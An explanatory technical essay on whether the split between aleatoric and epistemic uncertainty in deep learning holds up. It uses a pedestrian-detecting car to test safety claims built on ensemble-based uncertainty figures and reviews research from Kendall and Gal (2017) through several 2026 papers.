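# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep learning: whether the split holds up and what safety arguments can rest on it

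## The two kinds of uncertainty and the safety claims that use them

In deep learning, uncertainty quantification means giving each of a neural network's predictions a number for how far to trust it. Researchers commonly report two such numbers. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part they attribute to randomness or ambiguity in the data, and they usually call it irreducible. Epistemic uncertainty is the part they attribute to lack of knowledge, and they usually call it reducible. The two seem to call for different remedies, since a developer can collect more data to reduce epistemic uncertainty but has to accept aleatoric uncertainty. That makes the split attractive to anyone who must argue that a system is safe to use.

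### A pedestrian classifier and its hard cases

A car might use a neural network to estimate the probability that a patch of its camera's picture shows a pedestrian, and brake if that probability is high enough. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit many thousands of pictures that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

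Some images are hard to classify correctly. One is a night image so blurred that people cannot agree whether the dark upright shape is a person or a post. Another shows a velomobile, a pedal-driven tricycle with a closed shell, which appears only a handful of times in the training set. A third shows a deer standing in the road, but the training set contained no animals.

For each picture, the network gives a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities of the possible outputs, say 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "no pedestrian". Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. In nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 for an even split between two outputs, 0.33 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0.06 for a split of 99 to 1.

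The distribution from a single network is a poor guide to uncertainty on its own. The introductory paper *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test pictures that an image classifier mislabeled as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with probabilities of 83% and 88%. Even a sensible probability near one half is ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. Someone who speaks no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail is as unsure as someone calling a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while the toss stays uncertain until the coin lands.

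An ensemble is one way to tell these cases apart, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate it the gold standard in their survey of the methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. The developer trains several networks separately on the same task, from different random starting weights, and compares their outputs. Suppose five networks all return about 0.5 on the blurred night image, but return 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 on the velomobile. The average is 0.5 both times, so the averaged predictive distribution has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, which is the total uncertainty. On the night image, the networks agree and each network's own distribution is evenly spread, so practitioners classify the uncertainty as aleatoric. On the velomobile, much of the total comes from disagreement between the networks, and practitioners classify that part as epistemic. The usual formulas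 calculate an aleatoric part and an epistemic part that add up to the total.

The networks' outputs for the deer are harder to predict. The deer is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the inputs in the training set, and training did not determine what the networks return for it. Their outputs may scatter, as they did for the velomobile, or they may all be 0.02.

### From dice to deep learning

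The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the pair to a much older disagreement over whether a probability is the stable frequency of an event or a degree of belief. Engineers who build risk models adopted the words for two parts of the total uncertainty. In earthquake engineering, a committee on seismic hazard defined epistemic uncertainty as the kind due to incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon, which more data and research may reduce, and aleatory uncertainty (the engineers' spelling) as the kind inherent in a random phenomenon, which no further study could reduce. The expert panel that reviewed the committee's method in the National Academies'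 *Treatment of Uncertainty* already doubted that the line was clear, since it moves with the model the analyst picks.

Risk analysts wanted the split because it helps them decide what to do next. The Academies' 2023 report gives the example of a detector that sometimes falsely signals an attack. If nobody knows how often this happens, research before the decision may help. If the rate is well known and only the timing is random, the main remedy is a more reliable detector or an independent one.

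The split may make no difference where no such choice is available. The seismic panel pointed out that a rational person bets the same way on a coin before the flip, when the uncertainty is all aleatory, and after it, when the coin is still covered and the uncertainty is all epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise grant that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. It matters when one can refuse, delay or gather more information, as a car can by slowing down and taking another picture.

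Machine-learning researchers used the terms from about 2012, at first in scattered work such as a 2014 proposal by Senge and colleagues for medical decisions. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024), the terms became more popular after several papers by Yarin Gal and his co-authors in 2016 and 2017. Epistemic uncertainty also took on a narrower meaning. According to Gruber and colleagues, the missing knowledge in risk analysis could be expert judgement, further variables or the right kind of model. Deep-learning researchers tend to assume that their networks are flexible enough to fit whatever the truth is, so they came to treat epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the right weights, to be reduced with more training data.

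### What Kendall and Gal promised

Kendall and Gal (2017) open *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with the first death in a car with an assisted-driving system, in May 2016. The perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that the system would likely have avoided the disaster if it had assigned high uncertainty to that error. They define aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty from noise in the observations, such as sensor or motion noise, which remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's weights, and it "can be explained away given enough data".

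Their two tasks were estimating the distance of every pixel in a picture and labelling every pixel with the class of thing it belongs to. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they used dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They left it running at test time, passed each picture through 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied, which let them use one network in place of an ensemble. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty in the distance task, they gave the network an extra output for the expected size of the noise at each pixel. The network learns this output without noise labels. The training objective discounts errors at pixels where the output is high and adds a penalty for high values, so the output ends up large where the errors stay large.

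To see what affects the two figures, they trained networks on a quarter, a half and all of either Make3D, a set of pictures with laser-measured distances, or CamVid, a set of road scenes. They tested each network on further pictures from the same dataset and on pictures from NYUv2, an unrelated set of indoor scenes. The two tasks use different units, so the numbers can be compared only within a task.

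| Task | Training pictures | Test pictures | Aleatoric figure | Epistemic figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance | half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Distance | all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Distance | quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Distance | all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling | quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
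| Labelling | half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Labelling | all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling | quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Labelling | all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Kendall and Gal concluded that more data does not remove aleatoric uncertainty, and that on inputs unlike the training set, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty rises but the aleatoric estimate does not.

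The distance task supports them. With four times the data, the epistemic figure fell by almost two thirds while the aleatoric figure hardly changed, and only the epistemic figure rose on indoor scenes. The labelling task supports them less well. Its epistemic figure also fell with more data and was almost nine times as high on indoor scenes, but its aleatoric figure more than doubled there too. Adding more road scenes also did not lower the epistemic figure indoors. The paper allows for this in a caption, which says that training data explains epistemic uncertainty away, "but not for out-of-distribution data".

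An alarm threshold that suits one network may not suit another. The distance network trained on all the data had lower epistemic uncertainty on the unfamiliar indoor scenes (4.87) than the one trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar scenes (7.73).

Within single images, the uncertainty estimates were mostly high where one would expect. Aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects, far from the camera and on reflective surfaces. Epistemic uncertainty was high on things that were rare in the training set, which in one case were people. But when Kendall and Gal modelled each kind alone, the two ranked pixels in much the same order. They took this to suggest that each kind partly compensates when the other is not modelled.

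Kendall and Gal also qualify the term "irreducible". On their conference poster, they write that "increased sensor precision" can explain away aleatoric uncertainty. The noise in the blurred night image is therefore irreducible with this camera, but perhaps not with a better one.

Bickford Smith and colleagues have since objected that the 2017 work used each of the two words for several distinct quantities. The definitions are still standard, however. Gillis and Trappenberg repeat them almost unchanged but warn that the split is "a modeling convention".

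### Safety arguments and assurance deficits

A safety argument is a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe how engineers build one. The engineers start with the claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate and divide it into smaller claims, typically one for each hazard. They keep dividing until they can support each claim directly with evidence, such as a test report, and they record the context and assumptions as they go.

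For the car, one hazard is that it fails to brake for a person because the classifier returned a low probability. The matching claim is that this happens rarely enough, and the evidence might be the classifier's results on labelled test pictures. A sceptic can ask whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the test pictures resemble the streets where the car will drive, and whether the smaller claims, if true, would be enough to establish the large one.

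An assurance deficit is any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. Some deficits always remain, so Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to identify them and show that those left over are too small to cause concern. Camera perception is a hard case because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reports continuing debate over whether a convincing safety argument for such functions is possible.

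The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* lists the possible responses to a deficit: change the design, restrict how the system operates, gather the missing information, or accept the risk. It also calls these deficits "epistemic uncertainty", which can be confusing because the term there means what the engineers do not know about their system, while a network's epistemic uncertainty is a number computed from its outputs. The claims that follow all use such numbers to fill gaps in the engineers' knowledge.

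### The three claims

The acceptance claim is that the developer may accept the classifier's remaining errors because the pedestrians it still misses appear in pictures like the blurred night one, where the uncertainty is irreducible noise.

This argument requires a high aleatoric estimate to reflect noise in the image. If epistemic uncertainty can also raise the estimate, the developer will write off errors that more training would have fixed. The noise must also be irreducible by any means available to the developer, not only by collecting more images of the same kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when measured on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. For the car, the second feature could come from a heat camera or the next frame of the video. The argument must also show that the irreducible errors are acceptable, which no property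 of the network can establish. Even if nothing could have distinguished the person from the post, such misses must be rare enough at the speed the car drives at night.

The improvement claim is that the networks disagree about the velomobile because the training set had so few velomobiles, and that more training data will remove the remaining uncertainty.

Here the epistemic figure must be high because examples are missing, and the developer must be able to get them. Another million pictures of ordinary cars may do little to help with velomobiles. The class of models must also contain one that matches the process behind the data. Statisticians call the failure of this condition misspecification. When it occurs, more data can lead all the networks to agree on a wrong answer, so the epistemic figure falls while the error remains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think this worry can be set aside for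 deep networks because they can fit almost anything. Gruber and colleagues reply that this assumes all the relevant features are available and measured without error, which is not true in many applications. The streets must also stay much as they were, because more examples may not help if the process that produces them keeps changing.

The detection claim is that when a deer appears in front of a self-driving car, the model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty will rise, and a monitor will use it to detect the unfamiliar input in time for the car to slow down. Kendall and Gal made a general version of this claim, that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations absent from the model's training data.

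The figure must then rise for unfamiliar objects in general, including those nobody thought to test. With an ensemble, the networks have to disagree about the deer. If all five return 0.02, the monitor raises no alarm and the car drives on. The figure must also stay low in ordinary traffic, or the car will brake needlessly so often that its makers raise the threshold until it misses the deer too. Finally, the figure must be computed quickly. In the 2017 experiments, the network's base time was 150 milliseconds per picture, and the 50 passes often made it about 50 times slower, which comes to about seven and a half seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time.

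## Stating what could reduce the uncertainty

A developer who makes the acceptance claim asserts that nothing will reduce the uncertainty about the blurred night picture. One who makes the improvement claim asserts that more training pictures will reduce the uncertainty about the velomobile. Whether they are right depends on whether they may change the camera, the network, the roads where they collect pictures, or only the number of pictures. "Reducible" has no definite meaning until they specify what they may change, so a reviewer should ask about this before looking at any figures.

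### How a new measurement changes the label

Engineers made this point before the terms became common in deep learning. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), held, like the panel on seismic hazard, that the label depends on the analyst's model. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) reports the 2009 paper's conclusion that the label is a subjective choice, which modellers use to tell other people which uncertainties they mean to reduce and which to leave alone.

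Suppose that half of all pictures that look like the night picture show a person and half show a post. A perfect model would return 0.5, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. The developer then adds a heat camera. People are warm and posts are cold, so the new reading can tell them apart, but the network has not been trained on any labelled heat pictures and still returns 0.5. The street is the same, but there is now uncertainty only because the network hasn't learned what the heat reading means, and training will remove it. The aleatory uncertainty "transforms" into epistemic uncertainty, to use Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's word.

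An uncertainty can also change from epistemic to aleatory. The two engineers treat it as epistemic while the analyst is still prepared to gather information about it, and as aleatory once the analyst stops. For the car, that change comes when it must brake. Until then, the next video frame may show whether the dark shape moves, but afterward the car has to act on the pictures it has.

A richer model can also change whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a model that tracks more hidden quantities can in principle explain what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise.

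The label still has a factual basis. If the camera stays as it is, no amount of training will get the network past 0.5 on such pictures. People who disagree about whether that uncertainty is aleatoric usually disagree about whether the camera can be changed.

### One error with two labels

Kirchhof and colleagues sort the definitions in the machine-learning literature into nine schools and find that some contradict each other. One school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the chosen class, given infinite data. Another defines it as the variability of the outcome itself at each input, which excludes any error caused by too simple a model class.

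Their example is a linear model of a nonlinear process. Suppose, for instance, that the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the correct label is 1 between 4 and 6 and 0 everywhere else, with no noise. The best straight line for the probability of label 1 is flat at 0.2, because the pattern is symmetrical about the middle. That prediction has an entropy of 0.50 nats at every input, and infinite data will not lower it.

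If aleatoric uncertainty is defined as the error that remains with the best model in the class, all 0.50 nats are aleatoric. If it is defined as randomness in the outcome itself, it is zero, and the 0.50 nats are epistemic because a more flexible model would remove them. Statisticians call this error model bias.

Some researchers take it as an axiom that epistemic uncertainty disappears as the sample grows to infinity, which excludes model bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that choosing a stronger model class can also reduce uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, likewise count model bias as epistemic and criticize current estimators for missing it.

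This choice matters a lot for the acceptance claim. If "irreducible" means irreducible for the best model in the class, a developer whose network is too small can correctly call the network's errors irreducible.

Gruber and colleagues, writing as statisticians, doubt that two labels can adequately describe the many sources of uncertainty. They also find that the two parts don't separate cleanly even in linear regression, one of the simplest models. Linear regression can give an interval within which a new observation should fall, and the interval's width depends on both the noise in the observations and the error in estimating the line. These two contributions don't simply add up to the width. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the estimation error one of 4, the combined standard deviation is 5. The squares do add up, but even then the parts are not independent, because noisier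 observations also make the line harder to estimate, so a better sensor reduces both.

### A case where training data never help

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can conflict with the usual definition by constructing a small problem in which they disagree. The measure is mutual information, which is how far the entropy of a prediction would fall, on average, if one learned some unknown fact, such as the right weights. The definition is Kendall and Gal's, by which epistemic uncertainty is the part that enough data will explain away.

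The inputs in this problem come from two regions, 0 and 1. J is the hidden result of a single fair coin flip. In region 0, each label is a fresh coin flip, independent of J. In region 1, every label equals J. All the training data come from region 0, but the model has to predict a label in region 1.

For the car, region 1 could be a town the developer's fleet has never visited, where closed delivery pods use the road. Either all the pods carry a rider or none do, and pictures taken elsewhere provide no evidence about which is true.

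Without knowing J, one has to give both labels in region 1 the same probability, so the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Knowing J would remove all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information between J and the label is also log 2, and the aleatoric part is zero. Training labels from region 0 have the same distribution whatever the value of J, so they contain no information about it, and the mutual information stays at log 2 however many are added. A single label from region 1 would reveal J and reduce the mutual information to zero.

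All of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic according to the measure, but none of it is according to the definition, because training data never reduce it. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, it would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

The result also holds when the labels in region 1 are noisy. Suppose each label differs from J with probability 0.1. Even someone who knows J then has 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the next label, which is aleatoric. The other 0.368 nats are epistemic. The table gives both parts, in nats, after the developer collects different kinds of data.

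| Labels collected | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Any number from region 0 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| One from region 1 | 0.325 | 0.146 |
| Ten from region 1 | 0.325 | at most 0.006 |

The last row follows from a general bound. If each label in region 1 is wrong with probability ε, then at most (2√(ε(1−ε)))ᵏ nats of epistemic uncertainty remain after k labels. With ε = 0.1 this is 0.6ᵏ, or about 0.006 nats after ten labels.

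Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden fact. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source, while mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source. More of the same data would help with the velomobile, which appears a handful of times in the training set, but the pods require data from elsewhere. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty does not separate these two cases, so a developer who responds to it by collecting more of the same pictures may spend the whole budget on pictures that cannot help.

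Data from the wrong region can even raise the epistemic figure. Young shows that an observation reduces epistemic uncertainty by the information it gives about the hidden fact, minus the information it would still give about that fact to someone who already knew the label to be predicted. Such data give no information about the hidden fact by themselves, so the first amount is zero and epistemic uncertainty cannot fall. In a version with smooth curves, where the training inputs lay between −3 and 3 and the model had to predict at 4, the epistemic figure rose slightly at every step, from 0.0115 with two training points to 0.0145 with 32.

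In an extreme case, a sensor reading can turn all the aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without changing the total. Let J and the label be two independent fair coin flips, and let the sensor report only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing J would not help predict the label, so all 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the label are aleatoric. After the reading, knowing J would settle the label, so all 0.69 nats are epistemic. The heat camera had the same effect on the night picture before the network had learned to use it.

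Young proposes a test for whether more training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty. If the data cannot distinguish between the possible hidden facts, the epistemic figure never falls as the training set grows, so a clear fall rules this case out. In simulations, the test gave the right answer in all ten runs on a problem where data could help and in all ten on one where they could not. But it requires the true epistemic figure, which researchers can calculate only when they have set up the possibilities themselves. A flat curve is also weak evidence that data cannot help, because data that help very slowly produce one too.

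The construction has two limits. The contradiction is exact only if the training data never reach region 1. If they occasionally do, the epistemic part eventually shrinks, though perhaps too slowly to be practical. The calculation also depends on J being on the list of things the model is unsure about. Nobody gives a real network such a list, and Young also proves that the members of a trained ensemble can agree almost completely on this problem.

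### Apparent noise that a wider network removes

The pods show that the source of the data matters, and Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the size of the network does too. They argue that one should always ask which resource would reduce an uncertainty, and take their list of resources from statistical learning theory. More data reduces the error from seeing only a sample. A larger model class reduces the error from being unable to represent the true pattern, and more computing time can reduce the error from stopping short of the best fit.

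The experiments used pairs of numbers drawn at random, each labelled 0 or 1 with a probability set by a formula. The true probability was therefore known everywhere, which it never is for camera pictures. The two labels are equally likely along a curve. Each trained model was assessed on how far its predictions were from the true probabilities, and on whether the entropy of its predictions was higher or lower than the true entropy. Each experiment was repeated 100 times.

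The first experiment varied the amount of training data. With few examples, a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units was overconfident. Its entropy was too low, and its predictions were far from the true probabilities. As the training set grew, the predictions improved and the entropy rose to the true level. A reviewer who expects uncertainty to fall as knowledge improves would have mistaken this rise for a setback.

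Logistic regression, by contrast, can only draw a straight boundary. With more data it settled on the best straight line but remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted.

They then varied the width of the network from 1 to 64 units per layer, with either 200 or 20,000 training examples. With 20,000 examples, the networks with one or two units per layer were too uncertain, but wider networks were not. More data would not have helped the narrow networks, so someone who had only these would have attributed the excess uncertainty to noise.

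With 200 training examples, the networks predicted best at an intermediate width. Their confidence increased with width until they were overconfident. In one set of networks trained on the same 200 examples, those with 2 and 64 units per layer were equally far from the true probabilities, but the narrower one was underconfident and the wider one overconfident.

This is a toy problem with two inputs, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a car's camera system. But it does show that the uncertainty left when more data doesn't help isn't necessarily noise. A modern image classifier may be so large that excess uncertainty from a narrow network is a minor worry, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman suppose, but it may then have too little uncertainty about rare objects. A huge network trained on a handful of velomobile pictures is closer to the wide network trained on 200 examples, and its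 low entropy would be no reason to trust it.

### The defence of the split

Yusuf Sale, Nikita Kotelevskii, Maxim Panov and Eyke Hüllermeier defend the split against its critics in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). As Alamri and colleagues summarise their position, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what a stated setup allows to change, such as the amount of data, the features or the model class. The same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. The split's alleged failures, they write, are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" and do not count against the distinction itself.

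This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the distinction is meaningless because it is relative. Speed is still a meaningful idea even though a passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. This view also accounts for the heat camera example, where the label changed because the developer had moved to a setup with different options.

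*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants to predict a pendulum's swing but does not know exactly where the pendulum started. If the starting position is a fixed quantity that the analyst has measured badly, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a better sensor would reduce it. If the analyst is modelling a person who releases the pendulum from a slightly different place each time, the uncertainty is aleatoric.

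Like the risk analysts, they also want to keep the distinction because it helps people decide what to do. A controller, such as the software that steers a machine, can sometimes act to learn more about the system, but this is worth doing only if the uncertainty is epistemic.

If the stated setup allows the developer to collect labels in region 1, the uncertainty is reducible, so the developer calls it epistemic, which matches the mutual information. If the setup allows only more data from region 0, the uncertainty is irreducible and the developer has to call it aleatoric, but the mutual information still counts all of it as epistemic. A defender can reply to Young that the formula is wrong because it doesn't account for the setup. That position is consistent and preserves the two-way split.

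But this means giving up either the usual formula or the usual definition, which is what Young set out to prove. Young's paper anticipates the reply that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, by some data or other. That reply already drops the definition in terms of training data and makes reducibility relative to a way of collecting data. Alamri and colleagues reach a similar position. They accept the two terms once the learning scenario is precise, but find the literature's use of them overloaded. So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They still differ mostly on whether to keep two labels and state the setup each time, or to add a third label. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and objects that two labels are too few for all the quantities researchers want to discuss.

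The defence is weaker for published figures, which rarely come with a description of the setup. Young grants that few researchers would defend the usual definition if asked, but finds it built into their tools. Some systems request more data from the same source when the epistemic figure is high. Researchers also validate an estimator by showing that its figure falls as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did. In at least one widely used estimator, the formula itself makes the figure fall.

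Even careful authors do not always use the label "epistemic" in a way that supports a claim about reducibility. Sale, Bülte and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more information can in principle reduce. They then discuss systems whose sensors cannot distinguish between certain states. Each system is in one definite state, so they call the uncertainty about it epistemic, yet they say that it "persists indefinitely, regardless of measurement effort". It is reasonable to use the word for a fact the observer does not know, but no developer could base the improvement claim on this usage, because it does not imply that the observer can find the fact out.

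The defence is therefore right about the concept, but it is of little help to a safety argument that gives only a number. For example, a developer who can collect pictures only at home may accept the uncertainty about the pods if it is called aleatoric, although one labelled picture from the other town would resolve it. If it is called epistemic, the developer may train on more pictures from home, which will not reduce it. To avoid both mistakes, the developer has to say where the pictures come from.

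### What a usable statement must fix

Anyone who calls some uncertainty reducible or irreducible should specify the inputs, the model class, the source of any new data and the budget.

The inputs are whatever the system measures before it has to decide. For the car, that means the sensors, their resolution and the number of video frames available before it must brake. If the developer changes the sensor, the old statement no longer applies.

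The model class covers the type and size of the network. The developer should also report what happened with larger networks. The true probabilities are unknown for real pictures, but the developer can still put an upper limit on the noise. The usual training objective, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Its expected value on new pictures equals the true entropy plus a penalty for the network's distance from the true probabilities. The penalty is never negative, so the noise cannot exceed the lowest expected loss that any network achieves on those inputs. If a wider network lowers the loss on a large enough set of fresh night pictures, part of what the developer had called noise was not noise. If it doesn't, that may still be true, because some other kind of network might do better. Sale, Bülte and colleagues make the general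 point that one cannot tell from inside a model whether it is the right one.

A developer who proposes collecting new data should name the roads, the cameras and the way of choosing pictures, and estimate how often the difficult case will appear in that data. "More data" could mean another year of recordings from the same fleet, a trip to the town with the pods, or an afternoon with a hired velomobile on a test track, and these can have very different effects on the same uncertainty.

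The budget is the number of labelled pictures and the amount of computing time for training that the developer can afford. It matters even when the data source contains the difficult case, as Young's noisy construction shows. If one training example in a million comes from region 1, the 0.368 nats become reducible by the letter of the usual definition, since they shrink towards zero as the training set grows. But after 780,000 examples, at least 0.092 nats remain. To guarantee the 0.006 nats that ten labels from region 1 would ensure, the developer would need nearly 13 million examples.

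## Computing the two figures

Developers usually get both figures from one short calculation that uses only the outputs of several networks. It doesn't take into account the correct label, the camera, the source of any new pictures or the budget.

### The calculation for a classifier

1. Train several networks separately on the same task, or run one network several times with dropout left on.
2. Give them all the same input and record each predictive distribution.
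3. Average the distributions, class by class.
4. Take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
5. Take the entropy of each network's own distribution and average these entropies. This is the aleatoric figure.
6. Subtract the aleatoric figure from the total. What is left is the epistemic figure.

Write p₁ to p_N for the distributions of N networks and q for their average. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible outputs y. Then:

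- total = H(q)
- aleatoric = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)
- epistemic = H(q) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

For the velomobile, the five networks returned 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the total uncertainty was 0.693 nats. The entropies of the individual predictions are 0.199, 0.325, 0.693, 0.325 and 0.199, which average 0.348, leaving 0.345 for the epistemic figure. The formula therefore attributes half of the uncertainty to noise. About 40% of that half comes from the one network that returned 0.5. The formula gives the same result whether that network returned 0.5 because the picture is ambiguous or because it had learned little about velomobiles.

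The epistemic figure is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. If someone picks one of the networks at random and draws a label from its distribution, the figure measures how much knowing which network they picked reduces uncertainty about the label, on average. It is zero exactly when all the networks return the same distribution.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula began as a way to choose training examples. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) worked on active learning, where the model picks the next example for a person to label, and they wanted the example whose label would give the most information about the model's parameters. Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate example and every label it might receive, then estimating the entropy of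 a very large set of parameters. But mutual information is symmetric, so the label gives as much information about the parameters as the parameters give about the label, and the second quantity can be calculated from the entropies of the model's outputs alone. Houlsby and colleagues described the result as a search for the input on which the plausible parameter settings disagree most.

Alamri and colleagues trace reading the two terms as epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to Yarin Gal's work of 2016. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, then gave both the entropy version and a variance version. They tested the entropy version on the task it was made for, choosing new points to label. On three small problems, they used either the epistemic part or the total to choose points over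 150 rounds. Using the epistemic part led to better predictions on two of the problems and made little difference on the third, where the two figures behaved alike.

That is good evidence for the formula on small problems, but the same experiments showed that the split depends on how one obtains the networks. In theory, their weights should be drawn at random from all those that fit the data, with more plausible weights drawn more often. Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations of this sampling with a slow reference method, and only one gave a similar split.

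An ensemble is a further approximation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an ensemble's networks as sharing one training set and differing only in their random seeds. Alamri and colleagues divide disagreement into a part due to which data the developer happened to collect and a part due to randomness in training. An ensemble trained on a single dataset can show only the second part.

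### Three inputs

Suppose an ensemble with an even number of networks classifies three pictures as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The table gives the results in nats.

| Probability of one class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All networks return 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half return 0.99, half return 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All return 0.99 and are wrong | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

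When all the networks return 0.5, the formula classes all the uncertainty as aleatoric. That suits the blurred night picture, but networks that have not yet learned to use the heat camera produce the same figures. An epistemic figure of zero means only that the networks agree, and they may agree because none of them has learned anything.

The formula is most useful when the networks split into two groups that confidently give different answers. The total is the same as for the night picture, but the epistemic figure is high, as it should be, because at least half of the networks must be badly wrong.

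When all the networks are confident and wrong, both figures are low. This case matters most for the detection claim, and adjusting the alarm threshold won't fix it. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that the epistemic figure can never exceed the total, so it must be low when the networks' average prediction is confident. They were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. An attacker who pushes the probability of the wrong class towards 1 also lowers the maximum epistemic figure. The same can happen with the deer, without any attacker. If all five networks give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02, the total is 0.098 nats and the epistemic figure is zero.

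In all three cases the two parts add up to the total. They always will, because the last step of the calculation is a subtraction. They would add up even if the outputs came from five untrained networks, so this is no evidence that either part measures the kind of uncertainty it is named for. As Alamri and colleagues write, "A term is not epistemic/reducible by nature of its algebraic form."

They also show that the two figures leave out how far the networks' average prediction is from the truth. They draw outcomes from the networks' own predictions and ask how surprising these would be to someone who knew the true probabilities. Under log loss, the expected surprise is the sum of the aleatoric figure, the epistemic figure and a third term for this distance, which they call grounding. If the true probability is 0.01 and all the networks return 0.99, grounding is 4.50 nats, while the total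 uncertainty is 0.056. Nobody can calculate grounding on the road, because it requires the true probabilities. On labelled test pictures, though, a developer can calculate the log loss, which is 4.61 nats for each such error. A safety argument therefore needs tests against correct labels, which reveal confident errors, as well as the two figures.

### The variance version for distances

For a quantity such as the distance to a pedestrian, each network returns a mean and a variance, where the variance is its estimate of the noise. In the formula Kendall and Gal used for their distance task, the aleatoric part is the average of the networks' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. The two parts add up to the total variance.

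Suppose five networks estimate a pedestrian's distance as 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres, each with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The aleatoric part is 9 square metres, the epistemic part is 2, and the total is 11, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.3 metres.

This version has a limitation too, because it misses any disagreement between networks that predict the same mean. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, note that two networks can give the same mean and variance and still disagree. For example, one might put the pedestrian at either 10 or 30 metres with equal probability, while another might return a bell curve centred on 20 metres with the same variance. There would be good reason for a car to respond differently to these two predictions, but the variance of the means is zero.

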